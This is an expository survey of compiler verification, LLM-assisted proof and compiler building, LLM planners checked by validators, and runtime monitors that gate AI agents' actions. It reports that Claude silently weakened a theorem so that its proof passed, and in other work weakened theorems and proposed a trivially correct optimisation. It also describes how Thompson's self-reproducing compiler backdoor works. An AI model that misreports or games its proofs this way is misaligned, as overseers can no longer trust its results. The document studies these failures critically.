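The argument also weakens the 2019 contrast between external and intrinsic verification, because whether a check is external depends on where one draws the boundary of the compiler. Validate is external to Comp but part of Comp′, whose users cannot get code that Validate has not checked.

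### CompCert

CompCert, as Leroy described it in 2009, translates a large subset of C into assembly code for the PowerPC, a processor popular in avionics. It uses 14 passes and 8 intermediate languages. Each pass has its own proof, and if every pass preserves behaviour, so does the whole chain.

CompCert took about three person-years and 42,000 lines in the proof assistant Coq, since renamed Rocq. The compiler's algorithms make up 14% of those lines, the definitions of the languages 10%, and the proof 76%, which is more than five lines of proof for each line of compiler. Leroy describes CompCert as an "unremarkable" compiler that uses techniques from early-1990s textbooks. But on a small set of test programs, its code was on average only 12% slower than code from GCC at its second optimisation level, and more than twice as fast as GCC's unoptimised code.

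CompCert also contains validators. A program can use any number of variables, but a processor has few registers, so the compiler must decide which variables share one. Two variables must not share a register if the program still needs both values. Choosing registers well is a form of graph colouring, an NP-hard problem, and Leroy found his preferred method difficult to prove correct. Checking a finished assignment is easy because it only requires looking at each conflicting pair. He therefore left the colouring program unverified and wrote a small checker for its results, which he proved correct. If the check fails, compilation stops. Planners and plan validators divide the work in the same way.

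The proof for this pass has to relate the original variables to the registers. Leroy requires a variable to equal its register only while the program may still read the variable's current value, since a register may hold one variable early in the run and another later.

He wrote the verified parts of CompCert in Coq's own programming language, so the theorem is about the same functions that do the compiling. But Coq then translates them to Caml, and a Caml compiler turns them into a program. Leroy lists what users still have to trust:

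- the formal definitions of C and of PowerPC assembly
- the parser, assembler and linker, which nobody had verified
- Coq's translation to Caml, and the Caml compiler and runtime
- Coq itself

He worries least about Coq and considers the language definitions "perhaps the most delicate issue", because a person has to judge whether they match the C standard and ordinary programming practice.

### Random programs against eleven compilers

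Yang and colleagues independently tested CompCert using Csmith, their tool for generating random C programs that each have only one correct output. Generating such programs is difficult because Csmith has to avoid all 191 kinds of operation that the C standard lists as making a program meaningless. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their outputs. If one compiler's output differed from the rest, that compiler was probably wrong. The method would miss a mistake that all the compilers shared, but the researchers never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output.

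Over three years they reported 325 bugs in eleven compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, another widely used compiler. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid program and silently mistranslated another, and CompCert was no exception. One of the functions it got wrong was

```
int bar (unsigned x) {
  return -1 <= (1 && x);
}
```

The expression `1 && x` is a signed 0 or 1. Both are greater than −1, so the function should return 1. CompCert's code returned 0, as it would if −1 were read as a large unsigned number. This bug and five like it were in the front end, which was unverified. In response, Leroy's team extended the verified part to cover conversions of this kind.

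Two other bugs were in the definition of PowerPC assembly. CompCert produced an instruction containing the number −44,432, which does not fit in the instruction's 16-bit field. The definition omitted this limit, so the proof allowed the instruction. The assembler caught the mistake, so no faulty program resulted.

In about six years of processor time, Yang and colleagues found no wrong-code bugs in CompCert's middle passes, where all the other compilers they tested had them. This is strong evidence for the proof, since they designed their program generator, Csmith, mainly to test those passes. But Csmith did not generate floating-point numbers, recursion or function pointers, so the tests cover only part of the language. All the wrong-code bugs they found in CompCert were in components that Leroy had listed as trusted.

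### Validating LLVM from outside

LLVM has about 2.6 million lines of C++, and proving all of it correct is impractical. Lopes, Lee and colleagues (2021) instead built *Alive2*, a translation validator that needs no changes to LLVM. Alive2 takes a function before and after an optimisation, turns both versions into logical formulas, and uses the Z3 solver to look for an input on which the optimised function does something the original could not have done.

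Lopes and colleagues ran Alive2 on LLVM's own tests, about 36,000 of which cover optimisations of this kind. LLVM's developers rarely see these tests fail, because each test compares the optimised code with the text its author expected, which may itself be incorrect. Alive2 reported 121 violations, of which 15 were false alarms caused by Alive2 itself or by tests designed to fail. They reported 47 new bugs, and by publication they and LLVM's developers had fixed 28 of them.

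One bug involved adding four 8-bit numbers, *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*, with each addition flagged as never overflowing. LLVM rearranged the sum as (*a* + *c*) + (*b* + *d*) so that the processor could do two additions at once, but kept the flags. If *a* = *c* = 100 and *b* = *d* = −100, the running total in the original order is 0, then 100, then 0. In the new order, *a* + *c* is 200, which is too large for a signed 8-bit number. The flag is then wrong, and the result becomes what LLVM calls "poison", which later optimisations may not rely on. The fix was to drop the flags.

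Sometimes it was unclear whether an optimisation was correct because LLVM's reference manual was vague about how poison affects an instruction that chooses between two values. Lopes and colleagues counted at least five possible readings, and different parts of LLVM used several of them, which led to mistranslated programs. The developers had to agree on one meaning before anyone could judge the optimisations.

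Alive2 would work poorly as Validate in Leroy's construction, since its designers wanted to find bugs without raising false alarms. On five real programs, including the database SQLite, it examined about 24,400 changes that optimisations had made to functions. It confirmed 22% of them and found 84 violations. More than half of the changes involved features that Alive2 did not support, and it ran out of time or memory on about a quarter. A compiler that accepted only confirmed changes would have discarded more than three quarters of them.

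Alive2 is also unsound. It checks only a limited number of loop iterations, so it misses errors that appear later. Lopes and colleagues tested it on 36 known LLVM bugs, and it found 29. Detecting one of the seven it missed would have required about 65,000 iterations of a loop. They also found six soundness bugs in Z3, the solver on which all of Alive2's verdicts depend.

### A backdoor that is not in the source

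Csmith and Alive2 look for accidents, but a compiler can also contain a deliberate backdoor. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, his Turing Award lecture, described one that he had planted in the C compiler of the Unix operating system, which he had helped to create. It took three steps:

1. He changed the compiler's source so that, when it compiled the Unix login program, it added code that accepted a second password known to him. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this.
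2. He added another change that took effect when the compiler compiled *itself*. It inserted both changes into the new compiler.
3. He compiled this source, installed the resulting binary as the official compiler, and deleted both changes from the source.

The source is now clean, but the only compiler available to translate it is the altered binary, which puts both changes back. The second change has to reproduce its own code, so Thompson used a known technique for writing programs that print their own text.

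He concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects anyone from untrusted code. Even with a valid proof that the login program's source code accepts only correct passwords, the binary would still let Thompson in. A certificate of memory safety would not help either, because accepting a second password is memory-safe. A validator that compared the login program's source with its binary could detect the difference, unless the altered compiler had also compiled the validator.

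*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) proposes testing for such a backdoor with a second compiler. Let A be the suspect binary, *s* its source, and T an unrelated compiler for the same language. The test first compiles *s* with T to get a compiler X. X and A contain different machine code because different compilers produced them, but if A has no backdoor, both do what *s* describes. The test then compiles *s* again with X to get Y. If A has no backdoor and was itself built from *s* by a clean copy of the same compiler, Y and A should be bit-for-bit identical. If A has Thompson's backdoor, they differ because A contains extra code that Y lacks.

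T may have bugs or even a backdoor, as long as they don't affect how it compiles *s*. The compiler must also always produce the same output from the same input, because harmless details such as a time stamp would otherwise make Y and A differ. A match shows only that A corresponds to *s*. Someone still has to read *s*, or prove something about it, but what they find will then apply to A.

### Claude Code proves a compiler pass correct

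CompCert took years because people wrote its proofs by hand. Paraskevopoulou (February 2026), in *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, tested whether a language model could write such proofs. She reported using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Claude Opus 4.6 on one pass of CertiCoq, a compiler for Rocq's own programming language.

The pass gives a name to every intermediate result. For example, it turns f(g(x)) into "let r be g(x); let s be f(r); return s". Human experts had spent several months proving a closely related pass correct, and Claude had their finished proof to work from. An author had earlier tried to write the new proof by hand but gave up because of its complexity and a lack of time.

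Claude first tried to complete an abandoned attempt of about 1,200 lines and got stuck. Paraskevopoulou then had it start again and follow the structure of the human proof. She divided the work into stages, explained how the two passes corresponded, and often chose which case Claude should do next. She also pointed out that its first version of the main theorem lacked a condition the proof needed. Claude sometimes worked alone for hours. It could not finish one file, and she corrected two commands in it herself.

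The commits span about 96 hours, but she did not record how much of her own time the project took. Her detailed count is 7,783 lines of proof, though she gives a figure of about 6,000 elsewhere in the paper. The human-written proof of the related pass has 5,294 lines.

The theorem covers only programs that finish. To include programs that run forever, the human proof gives each program a supply of "fuel" that decreases with every step. It shows that if the source runs out, the compiled code also runs out, with at least as much fuel. This fails for the new pass because compilation can save steps. Applying one variable to another takes three steps in the source and two in the compiled code, so with two units of fuel only the compiled code finishes. Claude found this counterexample, which shows that the proof method does not work for this pass, not that the pass is wrong. Paraskevopoulou thinks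 counting steps differently would solve the problem. For now, the theorem would still hold if a program that runs forever stopped and returned an answer once compiled.

The result for whole programs is also weak for programs that return functions. It treats any two functions as matching, so it guarantees only that the compiled program returns some function.

Before Claude explained the problem with fuel, it had changed the theorem without saying so. It removed the lower limit on the compiled code's fuel and supplied zero, which makes every program run out. Rocq accepted the proof because the weaker statement was true. Paraskevopoulou noticed the change only when she reached the top-level theorem. She concludes that people still have to review the statements carefully.

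### A compiler written entirely by an agent

Rinard went on to have Claude Code write a whole compiler, Axon, which translates a small language resembling Fortran into ARM64 assembly (Rinard, 2026, *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler*). Claude wrote all the code and proofs in Lean in 34 days under his supervision. Axon has about 38,000 lines, of which 31,000 are theorems and their proofs. Others have used ten agents to build a simpler compiler, Radix, over a weekend, but it interprets programs instead of producing machine code.

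Axon uses two of Leroy's remedies. The basic translation is verified, and a further theorem guarantees that it produces code for every well-formed program. The nine optimisations are unverified, and each must supply a certificate. If the verified checker rejects the certificate, Axon discards the optimisation and keeps the code it had before.

This allows Axon to use optimisations that are not always correct. An early version of one assumed that if a loop sets a variable to a constant, the variable has that value throughout the loop. This is false if the loop sets it to 3 in one place and 4 in another, and the checker rejected the certificate in such a case. Axon could still safely use the optimisation on loops that set the variable to a single value, because the assumption holds for them.

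Rinard (2026), in *Quantitative Comparison of Credible Compilation and Verification In Coding Agent Compiler Development*, then had Claude write three optimisations in both ways:

| Optimisation | Agent's time with certificates | Agent's time with full proof | Lines of proof added for full proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing unreachable code | 18 min | 5 h 58 min | 4,348 |
| Removing unreachable code and unused assignments | 1 h 5 min | 8 h 11 min | 8,158 |
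| Constant propagation | 1 h 10 min | 9 h 40 min | 6,131 |

Full proof took 8 to 20 times as long as the certificate approach. These figures exclude the certificate checker, which already existed and has a proof of more than 4,500 lines. They also exclude improvements made to the checker during the experiment. With those included, Rinard puts the ratio at about 4. Certificates therefore save effort mainly when many optimisations can share one checker.

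Certificates also make changes easier. Claude suggested a new way of choosing registers for Axon that made some programs up to 1.85 times faster, and it wrote the code within minutes without having to change any proof. In the fully proved versions, even switching to a better data structure meant repairing the proof, and Claude tended to pick slow algorithms that were easy to reason about. On the largest test program, its proved version of constant propagation took almost ten times as long as the certificate version, including the time to check the certificate. On small programs the proved version was often faster, because checking a certificate takes longer than running such a simple optimisation.

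Certificates have their own drawbacks. Axon's checker sometimes rejected correct certificates, for instance because it could only handle comparisons with the variable on the left. Fixing each such case meant changing both the checker and its proof. Checking also makes compilation slow. With all optimisations on, Axon took 103 seconds to compile the largest test program, while a standard Fortran compiler took 0.14 seconds. The code Axon produced was on average about 2.2 times slower than that compiler's.

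Claude again tried to make its proofs easier by doing less. While building Axon, it had weakened theorems, added assumptions and left gaps. In the comparison, its first version of the optimisation removed an assignment only if nothing in the program read the variable. That version is correct but misses most of the useful cases. A correctness theorem does not reveal this, because an optimisation that changes nothing is also correct. Rinard had to insist on the full version.

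He did not read the verified code. He looked over the parts that the proofs assume are correct and found them "broadly plausibly correct", but did not audit them rigorously. These parts include about 700 lines defining the source language and the processor, and about 1,200 lines for reading programs and printing assembly. Axon also depends on Lean, the assembler, the operating system and the hardware.

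As with CompCert, one bug in Axon involved something the processor model left out. Axon stored values in register x18, which macOS reserves for its own use. An ordinary test caught the bug, but a proof could easily have missed it because the model describes the hardware and not the operating system's rules.

Axon's model can also round differently from a real ARM processor. ARM processors can multiply two numbers and add a third in one instruction, rounding only the final result, while the model rounds after the multiplication and again after the addition. The proof is correct for the processor in the model, but the last digit of an answer can be different on a real one.

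## Language-model planners paired with an external validator

A sound validator can make an unverified planner safe by checking every plan before release, as in Leroy's approach to unverified compilers. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) proposed using a language model as the planner in such a system. They argued that language models can neither plan nor check plans on their own, but are good at guessing candidates for other programs to check.

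### Propose, check and try again

An LLM-Modulo system works in a loop:

1. The model receives the problem and writes a candidate plan.
2. Several critics examine the plan, each for a different kind of mistake. If a critic needs the plan in another format, a language model may translate it.
3. If every *hard* critic accepts the plan, the system returns it.
4. Otherwise, a controller combines the objections into a new prompt and the model tries again, up to a set number of rounds.

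Hard critics are programs that check correctness, for instance whether each action's preconditions hold or whether a trip stays within budget. VAL can check plans written in PDDL. Soft critics judge qualities such as style and may be language models themselves. Feedback can be as brief as "try again", or it can list every error or suggest a repair. For instance, a model told that a hand holding block b cannot pick up block a might first put b on c.

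If the hard critics are sound, every plan the system returns is valid according to the domain model they use. But the system may return nothing, because the model may never guess a valid plan. Reaching the limit does not show that no plan exists, and asking the model whether one exists is little help. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) evaluated four older models on ten unsolvable tasks, and the models recognised them as unsolvable in only 32 of 360 attempts.

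GPT-4 alone solved about a third of Blocksworld problems. With feedback from the validator VAL over up to 15 rounds, it solved 82%, and it reached 70% in a logistics domain. It solved only about 10% in Mystery Blocksworld, the same puzzle with misleading names for the actions and facts. Kambhampati and colleagues also tried this feedback loop on travel planning, where GPT-3.5 Turbo had a success rate of 0.7% with the best earlier method. The loop raised the rate about sixfold, but only to around 4%.

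The travel results have a weaker guarantee than the Blocksworld results. A language model translated each itinerary from prose into a structured form for the critics, and language models also wrote the code for some critics. If the translation omitted a hotel's price, the budget critic could approve a trip that exceeds the budget. The guarantee therefore holds only if both the translation and the critics' code are correct.

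Kambhampati and colleagues concede that when an ordinary planner can solve a problem, it can use orders of magnitude less computation than a loop between a language model and a validator. They recommend the loop for problems that do not fit a planner's input language, because writing separate checks for a budget and a timetable is easier than writing one planner that handles both.

### GPT-4 as its own critic

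A language model could also serve as the hard critic, which would save people from writing one. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati tested this with GPT-4 in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024, published at ICLR 2025). They used 100 problems of each of four kinds: the Game of 24, which involves combining four numbers to make 24; graph colouring, which involves colouring the points of a network so that no two connected points match; Blocksworld; and Mystery Blocksworld.

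In one condition, GPT-4 proposed an answer, judged it in a separate query and tried again if it found a mistake. In others, a sound checker took over the judging and gave varying amounts of feedback. In the last two, GPT-4 received the original question again each time, with no feedback, until the checker accepted an answer or the attempts ran out. The table gives the percentage of problems solved:

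| Method | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 5 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
| GPT-4 judges its own answers | 3 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Sound checker, "wrong" only | 36 | 38 | 60 | 10 |
| Sound checker, first error | 38 | 37 | 87 | 8 |
| Sound checker, all errors | – | 34 | 83 | 6 |
| Up to 15 fresh attempts, sound checker | 28 | 40 | 68 | 9 |
| Up to 25 fresh attempts, sound checker | 42 | 44 | 72 | 14 |

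Self-checking made results worse in every domain except Blocksworld. In graph colouring, results fell because GPT-4 often rejected correct answers and ended with wrong ones. In a separate test, it rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings. In Blocksworld, it rejected 24 of 155 correct plans and accepted 64 of 345 faulty ones, so about a third of the plans it accepted were faulty.

Accepting a faulty plan is a more dangerous error in a loop, because each new attempt is another chance to make it. GPT-4 accepted 18.6% of faulty Blocksworld plans. If it wrote 15 faulty plans for one problem and its verdicts were independent, the probability that it would accept at least one is about 95%. A sound checker would accept none of them, no matter how many attempts the model made.

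Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of the feedback matters little, and that most of the gain comes from many guesses and a sound checker. Their figures support this for the two puzzles but not for Blocksworld, where naming the first error raised the success rate from 60% to 87%. More guesses also don't help equally on every problem. If GPT-4 had a 40% chance on each Blocksworld problem, 15 fresh attempts would solve nearly all of them. It solved 68%, so it must almost never guess a valid plan for many of the problems.

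### When self-checking works better

These results are for GPT-4. Models from late 2024 did better with more careful instructions. Bohnet and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to check its plan one action at a time by looking up the action's preconditions, testing them and writing down the next state. On problems with three to five blocks, this raised its success rate from 49.8% to 85.5%. A majority vote over five critiques raised it to 89.3%, close to the 91.5% the same model reached with VAL as its critic.

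The improvement depended on making the model imitate a validator. On problems with three to seven blocks, Gemini started at about 56% and reached 79.5% with the full instructions. Removing the domain model from the critique prompt lowered the result to 74.4%, and removing the numbered checking steps as well lowered it to 64.0%. When the prompt only asked Gemini to evaluate the plan, it reached 57.5%, almost no improvement. Even with the full instructions, the most common remaining error was accepting a faulty plan. With VAL as the critic, Gemini reached 92.7%.

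Whether a model can learn to replay plans reliably also depends on the domain. In *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026) studied transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. They proved, for an idealised form of training, that transformers can learn to check plans longer than any they trained on if every effect of every action changes something. Blocksworld meets this condition. For example, a hand that starts empty is empty again whenever the number of pick-ups equals the number of put-downs, so a model can tell whether the hand is empty by counting.

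Counting actions is not enough to check a plan in a domain where one action adds a red ball to a bag and another removes all the red balls. "Add, add, remove" and "add, remove, add" both contain two additions and one removal, but only the second leaves a red ball in the bag. A checker has to find the last action that affected the red balls, and Sarrof and colleagues proved that the guarantee does not extend to all domains of this kind. VAL avoids this problem by replaying the plan.

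Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested a weaker form of self-criticism and found that it helped little. They used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a smaller version of each because these models do not do long reasoning of their own. The models acted one step at a time, and any action with an unmet precondition ended the attempt. This happened in 67% of attempts at solvable tasks. When a second copy of the model reviewed each action first, it still happened in 66%, and 15% of attempts now ran out of steps because of the extra rounds. Unlike the critic in Bohnet and colleagues' method, this one judged single actions from the conversation so far and did not have to replay the whole plan.

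### Frontier models against competition planners

The evidence on whether language models can produce plans has changed a lot since 2024. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compares models with the winners of the 2023 International Planning Competition. The paper first appeared in November 2025 as *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, and the current version also covers Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model.

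The 360 tasks, 45 in each of eight competition domains, were newly generated so that the models could not have seen the answers. They were far harder than those in earlier studies of language models, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld. Each model received the PDDL files, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and no tools. The three planners each had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. A task counted as solved by a model only if VAL accepted the plan, whatever its length.

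Corrêa and colleagues also ran every task with the names of all actions, facts and objects replaced by random strings. This makes no difference to a planner, but it deprives a language model of clues such as the word "drive".

| System | Solved, normal names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
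| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over Scorpion Maidu does not hold in every domain. It solved 44 of 45 tasks about preparing sandwiches for children with allergies, while the planner solved 23, but in a domain with planetary rovers it solved only 16 and the planner solved 31. Because the planners also have different strengths, choosing the best of the three for each domain would solve 253 tasks, more than any model solved. The planners ran on a single processor core and often finished within seconds, while the models needed clusters of graphics processors.

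Gemini's written reasoning shows that, despite the random names, it often recognised four of the domains from their structure, including Blocksworld and the box-pushing game Sokoban. It may therefore have drawn on solutions from its training data. But in the four domains it never recognised, the random names reduced the number of tasks it solved by only seven in total, so memory of known puzzles cannot explain most of its performance.

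These models also wrote very long plans. GPT-5 found a valid 1,729-step plan for a lift carrying passengers, even though one wrong step would have invalidated it. The claim in the title of Kambhampati and colleagues' paper, that LLMs can't plan, no longer holds for models like these.

### What a validator adds to a good planner

Gemini 3.1 Pro still failed on 115 of the 360 tasks. When a conventional planner fails, it usually runs out of time or memory, so the user knows it found no plan. A language model may instead return an invalid plan that looks as convincing as a valid one, and one unmet precondition among a thousand steps is hard to spot by reading. *PlanningBench* (2026) found a similar pattern in tasks with many requirements. GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting scored 92 on average per requirement but only 63 on the main measure, which counts only plans that pass every check.

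In 2024, a validator compensated for the model's inability to plan. With a strong model, it separates valid plans from invalid ones, using a tiny fraction of the computation needed to produce them. The loop also becomes more useful as the model improves, because the model is more likely to reach a valid plan before the limit. Corrêa and colleagues allowed one attempt per task, so Gemini would presumably have solved more than 245 tasks if it had been given the errors VAL found and allowed to try again.

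Validators now also help to train models. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) uses VAL during training to reward plans that work, instead of rewarding resemblance to a reference plan. This makes VAL's soundness more important. Competition planners were not designed to exploit the bug that Abdulaziz and Lammich found in VAL, but training that rewards every accepted plan could reinforce invalid plans that VAL accepts because of the bug.

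### Having the model write a program

Having a language model reason through every new problem is expensive. The model can instead write a program once for a whole domain, either a *policy* that produces plans directly or a *heuristic* that guides a search.

In *Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs through Strategy Refinement and Reflection*, Stein, Hodel and colleagues (2025) had models write policies in Python. The model first writes a strategy in pseudocode, then follows it to produce plans for six small tasks, which VAL checks. If a plan fails, the model identifies the faulty part of the strategy and revises it. It then turns the strategy into Python and debugs the program on the same six tasks. In a logistics domain, the first strategy omitted the step of unloading a package from the truck before loading it onto a plane. VAL's error message led the model to add it.

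With DeepSeek-V3.2, the policies solved an average of 82% of test tasks across 17 domains, including all Blocksworld tasks, 60% of rover tasks and 30% of Beluga tasks. A conventional planner solved 98% within 30 minutes, but the best policies were faster on 97% of the tasks that both solved, and their plans for those tasks were only about 1.1 times as long. Producing the policies for all 17 domains cost about $5.50.

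A policy that passes its tests can still fail on other problems. Suppose a Blocksworld policy builds the goal tower from the bottom up and always takes the next block from the table. It solves the three-block problem, in which every block starts on the table. If c starts on top of a, the policy puts b on c and then tries to pick up a, which is still underneath c. VAL rejects the plan at this third action. A validator therefore stops the policy from releasing a bad plan, but the user still has no plan.

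Stein and colleagues read the policies that had solved every test task and concluded that these policies would solve any task the benchmark's generator could produce. But the generator doesn't produce every legal task. The policies for a car ferry, for example, assume that no car is on board at the start. The Lean proofs in *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* make such conditions explicit, which is an advantage over testing.

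### Why a bad heuristic cannot produce a bad plan

A heuristic leaves the building of the plan to a search algorithm, such as greedy best-first search:

1. Start a list that contains only the initial state, with an empty plan.
2. Take from the list the state that the heuristic rates as closest to the goal. If it satisfies the goal, return its plan.
3. Otherwise, find every action whose preconditions hold in this state. For each one, compute the next state and add it to the list with its plan, unless the search has already seen that state. Return to step 2.

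The search starts with an empty plan, which is trivially executable. Step 3 extends a plan only with an action whose preconditions hold, so every plan in the list is executable. Step 2 returns a plan only if it reaches the goal. The heuristic affects only the order in which the search examines states, so even a heuristic that always ranks the worst state first cannot make the search return an invalid plan.

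A bad heuristic can still waste a lot of time. It does little harm with three blocks and a hand, which allow only 22 arrangements, but on a large problem the search may run out of time or memory. Some searches also discard states that the heuristic marks as hopeless. If a mark is wrong, the search may miss the only plan and report that none exists. A* can return a plan that is valid but not the cheapest if the heuristic overestimates the remaining cost. The Lean proofs in *LeanPlan* rule out this last mistake.

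The argument also depends on the heuristic reading the state without changing it. Corrêa and colleagues had earlier used models to write heuristics in Python, where a function can change the data it receives. A heuristic that deleted a fact while counting it could corrupt the search, so the planner should give the heuristic a copy of the state. Running VAL on the finished plan would also catch this corruption.

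### A missing precondition

In the examples so far, the domain model has been correct. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that language models can also help write the domain model, with a human expert reviewing it once for each domain. If the reviewer misses a mistake, VAL will check plans against the wrong rules.

Suppose a model writes the rules for Blocksworld and forgets that a block must be clear before the hand picks it up from the table:

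| `pickup_from_table x` | Preconditions |
|---|---|
| Correct | `handEmpty`, `onTable x`, `clear x` |
| Model's version | `handEmpty`, `onTable x` |

This time, a starts on top of b, while b and c are on the table. The goal is still a on b and b on c. The correct solution takes a off b, puts it on the table and then builds the tower, which takes six actions. Under the faulty rules, two are enough:

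| After | Facts that are true |
|---|---|
| the start | `handEmpty`; `on a b`; `onTable` b, c; `clear` a, c |
| `pickup_from_table b` | `holding b`; `on a b`; `onTable c`; `clear` a, c |
| `putdown_on_stack b c` | `handEmpty`; `on a b`; `on b c`; `onTable c`; `clear a` |

VAL accepts the plan because the final facts describe the right tower. But a real hand reaching for b from above would hit a. With the correct rules, VAL would reject the first action because b is not clear.

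A planner that looks for short plans will choose this plan over the correct one, so it tends to find the places where a domain model is too permissive. An *extra* precondition, by contrast, makes valid plans look invalid, and somebody will probably notice when the planner finds no solution to an easy problem. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) uses feedback from a planner to improve PDDL written by language models. Such feedback can therefore expose files that are malformed or unsolvable, but it would not expose the missing `clear x`, because the planner still finds a plan.

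### Testing domain models that AI has written

One way to find such mistakes is to run the plans under rules that the model has not seen. In *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026), a language model receives a plain-English description and the names of the actions, and has to work out the facts, preconditions and effects itself. It can check its PDDL files with VAL's parser and ask a conventional planner for a plan. A second language model compares the plan with the English description and reports violations. A separate environment then executes the plan under hidden, human-supplied rules.

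With DeepSeek v4 Flash, the system solved 95 of 106 problems in four test domains. For two problems it found no plan, and for nine it found a plan that failed under the hidden rules. A validator that used the generated PDDL would presumably have accepted all nine. Weaker models made this mistake more often:

| Model | Plans that worked | Plans that failed under the hidden rules |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 95 | 9 |
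| Gemma 4 31b | 65 | 31 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 56 | 21 |
| Qwen 3.6 35b | 11 | 49 |

Some failures may come from translation rather than a wrong domain model, because a language model also converted each plan into the environment's format. When Laule and colleagues gave that model plans from the correct PDDL files, 98.1% of the translated plans worked.

Models made a mistake much like the missing `clear x` in one test domain, Ring and Peg, where a robot moves coloured rings between pegs. The English description never mentions that a ring underneath another one cannot move, and models often left this rule out. Without the second language model to criticise the plans, the success rate in this domain fell from 93.3% to 40%. A program can check a plan against formal rules, but it cannot prove that the rules match an English description that leaves some of them unstated, so even an unsound critic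 is useful here.

*Grading the Graders* (2026) reports a similar source of failure in language-model reasoning more generally. Its verifier gave the right answer in all 42 unit tests, and every failure in its catalogue came from what the verifier was given to check. In some cases, the model under test had supplied the wrong subproblem or had itself declared the condition to verify. Specifications for ordinary programs can have the same kind of error.

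Laule and colleagues' test has hidden rules because people had already written a correct model of the domain. A user with a new domain has no such model, but can give the planner goals that should be impossible, as Havelund and colleagues did with their rover. In the Blocksworld example, one such goal is to hold b while a is still on top of it. No plan achieves this under the correct rules, but under the faulty ones the planner finds a plan with a single action.

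## Checking an AI agent's actions while it runs

A plan can pass every check and still fail if the world changes afterward. Suppose VAL accepts the four-action Blocksworld plan, which begins by picking up b from the table, and someone then puts a on top of b. The plan is still valid for the problem file, but a hand reaching for b will hit a.

Many AI agents have no finished plan to check. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to refund the person who sent them money last week. The agent learns who that person is and how much they sent only when it reads the list of transactions, so nobody could check the payment before then.

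A runtime monitor deals with both problems by checking each action just before it happens:

1. The agent proposes an action, such as a call to a payment tool, and the monitor intercepts it before it takes effect.
2. The monitor evaluates a rule on the action and the current state, which may include what the agent has done so far.
3. It allows the action, blocks it, or holds it until a person decides.

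In the Blocksworld example, a monitor with a camera would find that `clear b` is now false and block the first action. VAL tests the same precondition on predicted facts, while the monitor uses observed ones and so also depends on the camera. *OpenKedge* (2026) applies the idea to databases. One of its rules stops an agent with a trust score below 0.8 from changing a record that a person has edited within the last hour.

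The world can change between the check and the action. This hardly matters if the action follows immediately, but if a person takes an hour to approve it, the monitor should check the facts again.

### What a monitor can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) describes monitors as small automata. For the rule "send no messages after reading a file", the automaton has two states, "no file read" and "file read". Reading a file moves the automaton from the first state to the second, where it accepts any action except sending. If the program then tries to send a message, the monitor stops the program.

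Schneider proved that monitors of this kind can enforce only *safety properties*. A run that violates a safety property does so at a definite step, and nothing later can repair the violation. A monitor can intervene just before that step. A requirement that something good eventually happens has no such step, because the good thing could still happen later.

| Requirement | Can a monitor enforce it? | Reason |
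|---|---|---|
| The program sends nothing after reading a file | Yes | It can block the send |
| Every customer who pays eventually gets the service | No | However long the customer has waited, the service may still come |
| Nobody waits more than 1,000 program steps for a resource | Yes | It can stop the program |
| Nobody waits more than 10 seconds for a resource | No | It cannot stop the clock |
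| Outsiders learn nothing about a secret | No | The answer depends on what they would have seen in other runs |

The fourth requirement is a safety property, but a monitor cannot enforce it. Being a safety property is therefore necessary for enforcement but not sufficient. A monitor can enforce a stricter rule in place of the fifth requirement, such as the ban on sending messages after reading, but this also blocks harmless messages.

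Some monitors, called *edit automata*, can insert actions or hold them back as well as block them. *Verifying Policy Enforcers* (2017) describes one for a mobile app that has to release the media player before stopping. If the app fails to do this, the automaton inserts the release.

Tool calls that can't be undone limit which rules a monitor can enforce. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) considers the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. An edit automaton can enforce this rule by holding the payment back until the agent proposes the confirmation. A gate that has to decide immediately can't. If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it blocks the payment, it interferes with an agent that was about to confirm. Such a gate can easily enforce a daily limit on transfers to each recipient, because it only has to keep a running total. Ray's proof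 assumes that the gate gets correct answers about each action. When a rule depends on a fallible judge, such as one deciding whether an email contains personal information, the guarantee is at best statistical.

A monitor could enforce any prohibition by blocking every action, so safety measurements mean little without the share of tasks the agent still completes.

### AgentSpec's rules

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, provide a small language for writing such rules. This one is for a household robot:

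```
rule @stop_pouring_damage
trigger pour
check !is_into_wettable_object
enforce stop
end
```

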